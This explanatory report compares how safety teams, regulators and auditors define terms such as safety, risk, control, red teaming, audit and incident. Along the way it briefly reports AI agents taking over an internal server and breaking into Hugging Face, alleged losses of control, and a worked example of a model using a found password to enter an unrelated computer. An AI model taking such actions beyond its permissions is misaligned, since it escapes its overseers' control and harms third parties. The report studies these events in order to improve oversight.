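|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model avoids serious harm | Any remaining risk is low enough to accept | The company does what its rules require to prevent harm |
| Risk | How likely a harm is, and how bad | A kind or size of possible harm that triggers a duty | Any uncertainty the company has to manage |
| Control | The ability to direct or stop a model | In the EU, a provider's assessment of its own product | A measure meant to affect a risk |
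| Evaluation | A test of a model | An inquiry into a model or a company's compliance | Any weighing of evidence, including evidence about management |
| Red teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | A kind of testing the law may require | Work whose scope and quality need checking |
| Audit | Sometimes a search for hidden flaws in a model | An examination that the law requires or regulates | An examination against stated criteria |
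| Incident | An event that staff should respond to | An event serious enough to report | A sign that a rule or control may have failed |
| Independent | Separate from the people who built the model | Free of a financial interest in the developer | Free of any stake in the work under examination |

### Safety

Engineers have long used "safety" to mean that risk is low enough to accept. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) cites IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to health, property or the environment. This sense suits a regulator, who can decide how much risk is acceptable and keep products that exceed it off the market. But it leaves out much of what worries people about AI, such as a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence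 Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats safety as one quality of trustworthy AI and lists security, privacy and fairness separately.

AI researchers also disagree among themselves about what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, contrasts a broad sense, preventing harm from AI in general, with a narrower one focused on catastrophes. It finds both in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which begins with accidents and misuse and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. Researchers differ over whether safety covers deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, while Brundage and colleagues include harm that a user causes on purpose. If a criminal gets a model to write malware, that would be a safety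 failure under the second definition but not the first.

The distinction between safety and security caused practical problems at OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, the company has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026, staff treated the agents' takeover of an internal server as a security problem, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. This did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate, and four days later they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI partly blamed behaviour that fitted neither category, but that does not explain why responders had let an earlier test continue.

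### Risk

Safety teams use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. They can rarely calculate either, so they often judge risk by a model's capabilities instead. OpenAI sorts models into "risk tiers", but the tiers mostly describe capabilities. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. How likely anyone is to use it that way depends on the safeguards and on who has access.

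ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. The chance that a product works better than expected would count. This definition makes sense for an auditor who wants to know whether a company deals with uncertainty in an orderly way, though it looks strange in a document about responsible AI. The standard also requires a separate assessment of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. Financial auditors use "risk" in another sense when they speak of "audit risk", the chance that they will approve accounts that are seriously wrong.

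Legal definitions set a threshold for risk, which is numerical in California's definition of "catastrophic risk" but not in the EU's definition of "systemic risk." OpenAI's governance framework uses "systemic risk" for both and gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example, although California also counts serious injuries. A model that might seriously injure 60 people without killing any would meet California's definition but not the example. OpenAI does not present the example as a complete definition, so the omission is probably loose drafting, but staff who relied on the example could miss such a case.

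OpenAI also uses a much higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

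A model that could foreseeably help someone carry out an attack that kills 200 people would pose a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, if the attack were of a kind the law covers. The same attack would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" and probably would not be what Anthropic means by a catastrophe. A safety team could therefore truthfully report that the model posed no catastrophic risk under company policy, and an official who read the report with SB 53 in mind would wrongly conclude that it posed none under the law.

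The term also passed from companies to legislators. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53 and other laws. California attached numbers to the term, and Anthropic now needs a footnote to explain that it does not use it in California's sense.

### Control

ISO/IEC define a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, and add that controls may not have the intended effect. A filter that misses half of all dangerous requests is therefore still a control. Safety researchers use "control" to mean power over the model itself. OpenAI describes "loss of control" as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An auditor could correctly find that every control worked as designed while the safety team correctly reported that nobody could control the model.

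"Internal control" causes more confusion. Accountants use it for procedures that make sure staff follow company rules, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment. Under the EU AI Act, it means a provider's procedure for assessing its own product. After the White House meeting in September, Mark Zuckerberg said the companies would develop "robust internal controls", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). An accountant would probably take this to mean approval procedures, and an engineer monitoring software. Companies need both, since software that detects an escape is of little use if nobody has to respond to the alert.

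### Evaluation

Most safety teams use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, but they disagree about which tests qualify. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some people use "AI evaluation" only for benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, while others include red teaming and studies with human participants. "We evaluated the model for biological risk" could therefore describe an automated quiz that took an afternoon or a months-long trial in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without the model and compared their results.

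Auditors apply the word "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the company operating it. They distinguish this from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. In ISO/IEC 42001, "performance evaluation" covers internal audits and management's review of the results. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, treats an audit as one kind of evaluation, while Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation as part of an audit.

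Regulators want an evaluation to give a definite answer, which researchers often cannot provide. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off capability test as only a lower limit on what a model can do, but it also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability. These positions are a little hard to reconcile, since a lower limit is weak evidence about the most a model can do. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, which is a cautious way to turn an uncertain estimate into the yes or no that a rule requires.

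### Red teaming

NTIA defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with its developer. The testers act like adversaries and change their approach as they learn, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every model. In cybersecurity, a red team often also tests whether the defending staff notice the attack and how they respond. A company could therefore red-team a model thoroughly in NTIA's sense without learning how its on-call staff would handle an attack.

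*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and that researchers worry it can be more of a performance than a way of reducing risk. Automation has made the term even less clear, because software that runs thousands of prepared attacks on a model looks much like a benchmark.

Developers often summarise such tests with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when these rates validly measure a system's safety. Two teams can report different rates for equally vulnerable models if they count successes differently. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on any one attempt. A team that counts single attempts will report a success rate of about 1%. A team that makes ten attempts and counts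 a success when any of them works will report almost 10%, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. That is a sensible use, since a failed attack proves little. A regulator can check that a developer carried out the red teaming a law requires, but an auditor should also ask who attacked the model, for how long, what counted as success, and whether anyone fixed the weaknesses.

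### Audit

ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The standard explicitly includes internal audits, which a company's own staff can carry out. NTIA accepts that companies can audit themselves but uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. An examination by a company's employees can therefore be an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 but not in NTIA's usage.

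Some researchers distinguish audits of a company's processes from audits of its technology. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for the two combined and "audit" for the technological part alone. It presents "assurance" as the better term because "audit" can sound punitive and backward-looking, while "assurance" suggests a continuing and perhaps voluntary effort to improve. The friendlier word may persuade more companies to take part. But the punitive sound of "audit" reminds readers that a company can fail, which matters because an examination that no company can fail gives outsiders little reason for confidence.

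NTIA uses "assurance" in a sense closer to the accountant's. If a company promises "third-party assurance" and means only that someone will help it improve, an accountant could misread that as a promise of a particular level of confidence.

Safety researchers sometimes audit models instead of companies. Anthropic plan to use red teaming to test their "auditing methods", meaning ways of examining how a model tends to behave. About once a year, Anthropic also commission an outside "review" that covers whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were good. This is close to what an auditor would call an audit. In a separate "external review" of Anthropic's risk reports, outside experts judge the company's reasoning and say whether they agree with it. An accountant might take "review" in either case to mean a limited-assurance review.

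### Independent

An internal auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 can work for the company but should not examine their own work. Certification has stricter rules. A company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets 42001, and in 42006, a companion standard, ISO/IEC (2025) treat this as a third-party activity. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that accredits certifiers, reproduces many of the requirements:

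- A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.
- Employees who have advised a client on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing it.
- The certifier needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

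Certifiers may still teach public courses, and may point out room for improvement as long as they don't recommend a specific solution. A ban like the one on renaming internal audits would close a similar loophole in California's rules for auditors.

Anthropic's conditions for external reviewers concentrate on money and personal ties. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and gives the example of avoiding teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

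A consulting firm that advised a developer on risk last year, but has no shares or relatives there, could probably audit the developer under Illinois law, which excludes auditors only for financial interests. The firm would also meet Anthropic's minimum rules on conflicts, but the ISO/IEC rules would have barred it from giving that advice to a certification client. A reviewer who has never advised the developer but shares a flat with one of its engineers would be excluded by Anthropic's rules if the developer were Anthropic, though probably not by Illinois law. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the reviewer would have to disclose the relationship and could take part only after showing that it created no conflict of interest.

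Rules about shares, advice and flatmates also do not cover examiners who can answer a question freely but cannot choose it, as was the case for METR's investigators at OpenAI.

### Incident

OpenAI's response plan for AI safety incidents has a broad scope and uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making". Staff first judge whether an event is an incident and how severe it is, then investigate and contain it. They separately determine whether the law requires a report. This order is sensible because an engineer responding to an alert should not have to estimate property damage before stopping a test.

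Regulators need a narrower category because they would otherwise receive reports of every odd result. California's "critical safety incident" and the EU's "serious incident" therefore depend largely on harm that has already happened. OpenAI could respond to all 80 or more losses of control that California alleges and still have few or none to report under SB 53. Anyone comparing two developers by their "number of incidents" has to know which sense each is using, or the company with the most careful staff may look the most dangerous.

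An auditor is more interested in what ISO/IEC 42001 calls a nonconformity, a requirement the company has not fulfilled. A skipped safety test is a nonconformity even if nothing goes wrong, while a new kind of attack can cause serious damage without anyone breaking a rule. The standard for certifiers connects the two by requiring that an audit team be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affect people back to the part of the management system they came from.

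### One finding in three reports

Imagine that a developer tests a model on 1,000 software repairs. In three runs, the model finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a second test computer that has nothing to do with the task. It does not hide this, and it affects no outside system. The safety team might write:

> The model acted outside its task in 3 of 1,000 runs, or 0.3% (95% confidence interval: 0.06% to 0.87%). In all three, the repair was impossible with the tools we had provided. The model did not conceal its actions. The rate in ordinary use may differ.

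The confidence interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, assuming the runs were independent. It is wide because there were only three cases. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, 0.3% would mean about 3,000 unauthorised actions, but the interval runs from about 600 to 8,700. The figure also depends on what the team counted. A stricter researcher might also count every run in which the model only opened an unrelated file, and report a much higher rate.

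A state official applying SB 53 might write:

> A model entered a test computer without permission. Nobody was hurt, no property was damaged, and the model did not deceive the developer. This was not a critical safety incident, and the developer had no duty to report it.

The official has said whether the law requires anything, which the safety team did not address. But the official's account omits the rate, and would have been the same if the model had left its task in 300 runs. It also omits the explanation, which another developer could use to avoid setting impossible tasks. In practice the official would probably write nothing, because a developer with no duty to report the event would have little reason to do so.

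An auditor might write:

> The criterion is the requirement in the company's safety framework that a manager review, within two working days, any action outside a model's task. The evidence is the test records and the review log. The finding is that managers reviewed two cases on time and the third after nine days. The conclusion is that there was one nonconformity.

Only the auditor's report shows that a warning went unread for nine days, which is important given what happened at OpenAI. But the report contains almost nothing about the model, and a director could conclude that the main problem was late paperwork. If the framework had set no deadline, the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

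The auditor also relies on the safety team to find the three cases. An auditor who instead read 100 of the 1,000 transcripts at random would have a 73% chance of seeing none of the three.

The three reports describe the same events as a 0.3% rate, no reportable incident and one nonconformity. All three are correct, but a journalist who read them together could easily think they contradicted one another. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist that could reduce the confusion. It covers, among other things, which parts of a system were tested, whether the test measured capabilities, tendencies or risks, and whether the testers had enough time and computing power. The official and the auditor would learn from a card attached to this finding that the test measured a tendency and that the model had faced three impossible tasks. They would still have to apply their own rules, but their readers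 could learn much of what those rules leave out.

### Research on the vocabulary

The largest collection of definitions comes from NIST. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team with backgrounds in the humanities, linguistics, data science and computer science compiled it. They began in early 2022 and had about 150 terms by May. They searched technical standards, government reports, academic papers and textbooks, and used journalism and websites where necessary. Each term could have up to five definitions and a separate legal one. Of the 511 terms in the final collection, 218 (43%) had at least two definitions.

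The 43% is a rough guide to disagreement. Two definitions can mean nearly the same thing, and people may use a term in several ways even if the team found only one definition. The team also deliberately added definitions when a term had several meanings, because it wanted broad coverage.

The European Union and the United States tried to agree on a shorter shared list. When officials asked for comments on the first edition, they received 34 contributions, according to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted the responses into three groups, one of which was proposals to amend existing definitions.

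Both projects compared written definitions but did not test whether an engineer, an official and an auditor understand the same sentence differently, or how often such differences lead to bad decisions. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving each group the three reports above and asking whether the developer should release the model.

### The argument over a common glossary

Auditors have shown that common definitions can work. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic terms and clause titles with other management standards, including those on quality and information security, so an auditor who knows one can follow the others more easily. Common definitions also help when several governments want the same information. Because Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, a developer can use one analysis to decide whether it must report to either state.

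However, using a single definition of "incident" for every purpose would do harm. If California adopted the definition OpenAI's responders use, developers would have to report every minor test failure, and if the responders adopted California's, they might wait for casualties before stopping a test. A single definition of "risk" would also cause problems, because researchers need to revise their estimates as models change, while a company needs to know in advance which legal threshold applies to it.

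Atherton and colleagues write that the purpose of NIST's glossary is to make people aware of the different meanings in use. NIST did not try to impose one meaning per term, which is modest but appropriate because people need the words for different purposes. It released the glossary as a beta spreadsheet and promised a final version later.

An official order can make people use the same word while they still mean different things by it. On the day of the White House accord, President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but a federal document on "super intelligence" may now be about ordinary software such as a spam filter.

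Vague words can also be useful for a time. To define "independent external auditor or evaluator" in the accord, six rival companies and the White House would have had to agree on who was suitable, which people in Washington were still arguing about. Leaving the term undefined probably made the accord easier to sign, though public pressure also helped. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

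Under the accord, each company decides for itself what a vague word means, and the same is true of company frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the level of assurance required is very unclear. A phrase like this helps colleagues agree on a policy, but it doesn't give auditors a definite standard to test against.

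The three communities should keep separate definitions of "risk", "incident" and "control", and state in each document which one they are using. "Independent" and "audit" need a shared minimum definition, because companies use these words to reassure people who will never read the definitions. A company should be able to advertise an independent audit only if the auditor had no financial interest in the company, took no part in the work being audited, and published the criteria and the level of assurance. This would conflict somewhat with existing standards, but companies could still call an ISO-style examination by their own staff an "internal audit".

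Governments could also agree on a common format for describing an event: what the model did, how often, under what conditions, what it had access to, and what harm followed. California, Illinois and the EU could then apply their own thresholds to the same description, and the developer would need to write only one.
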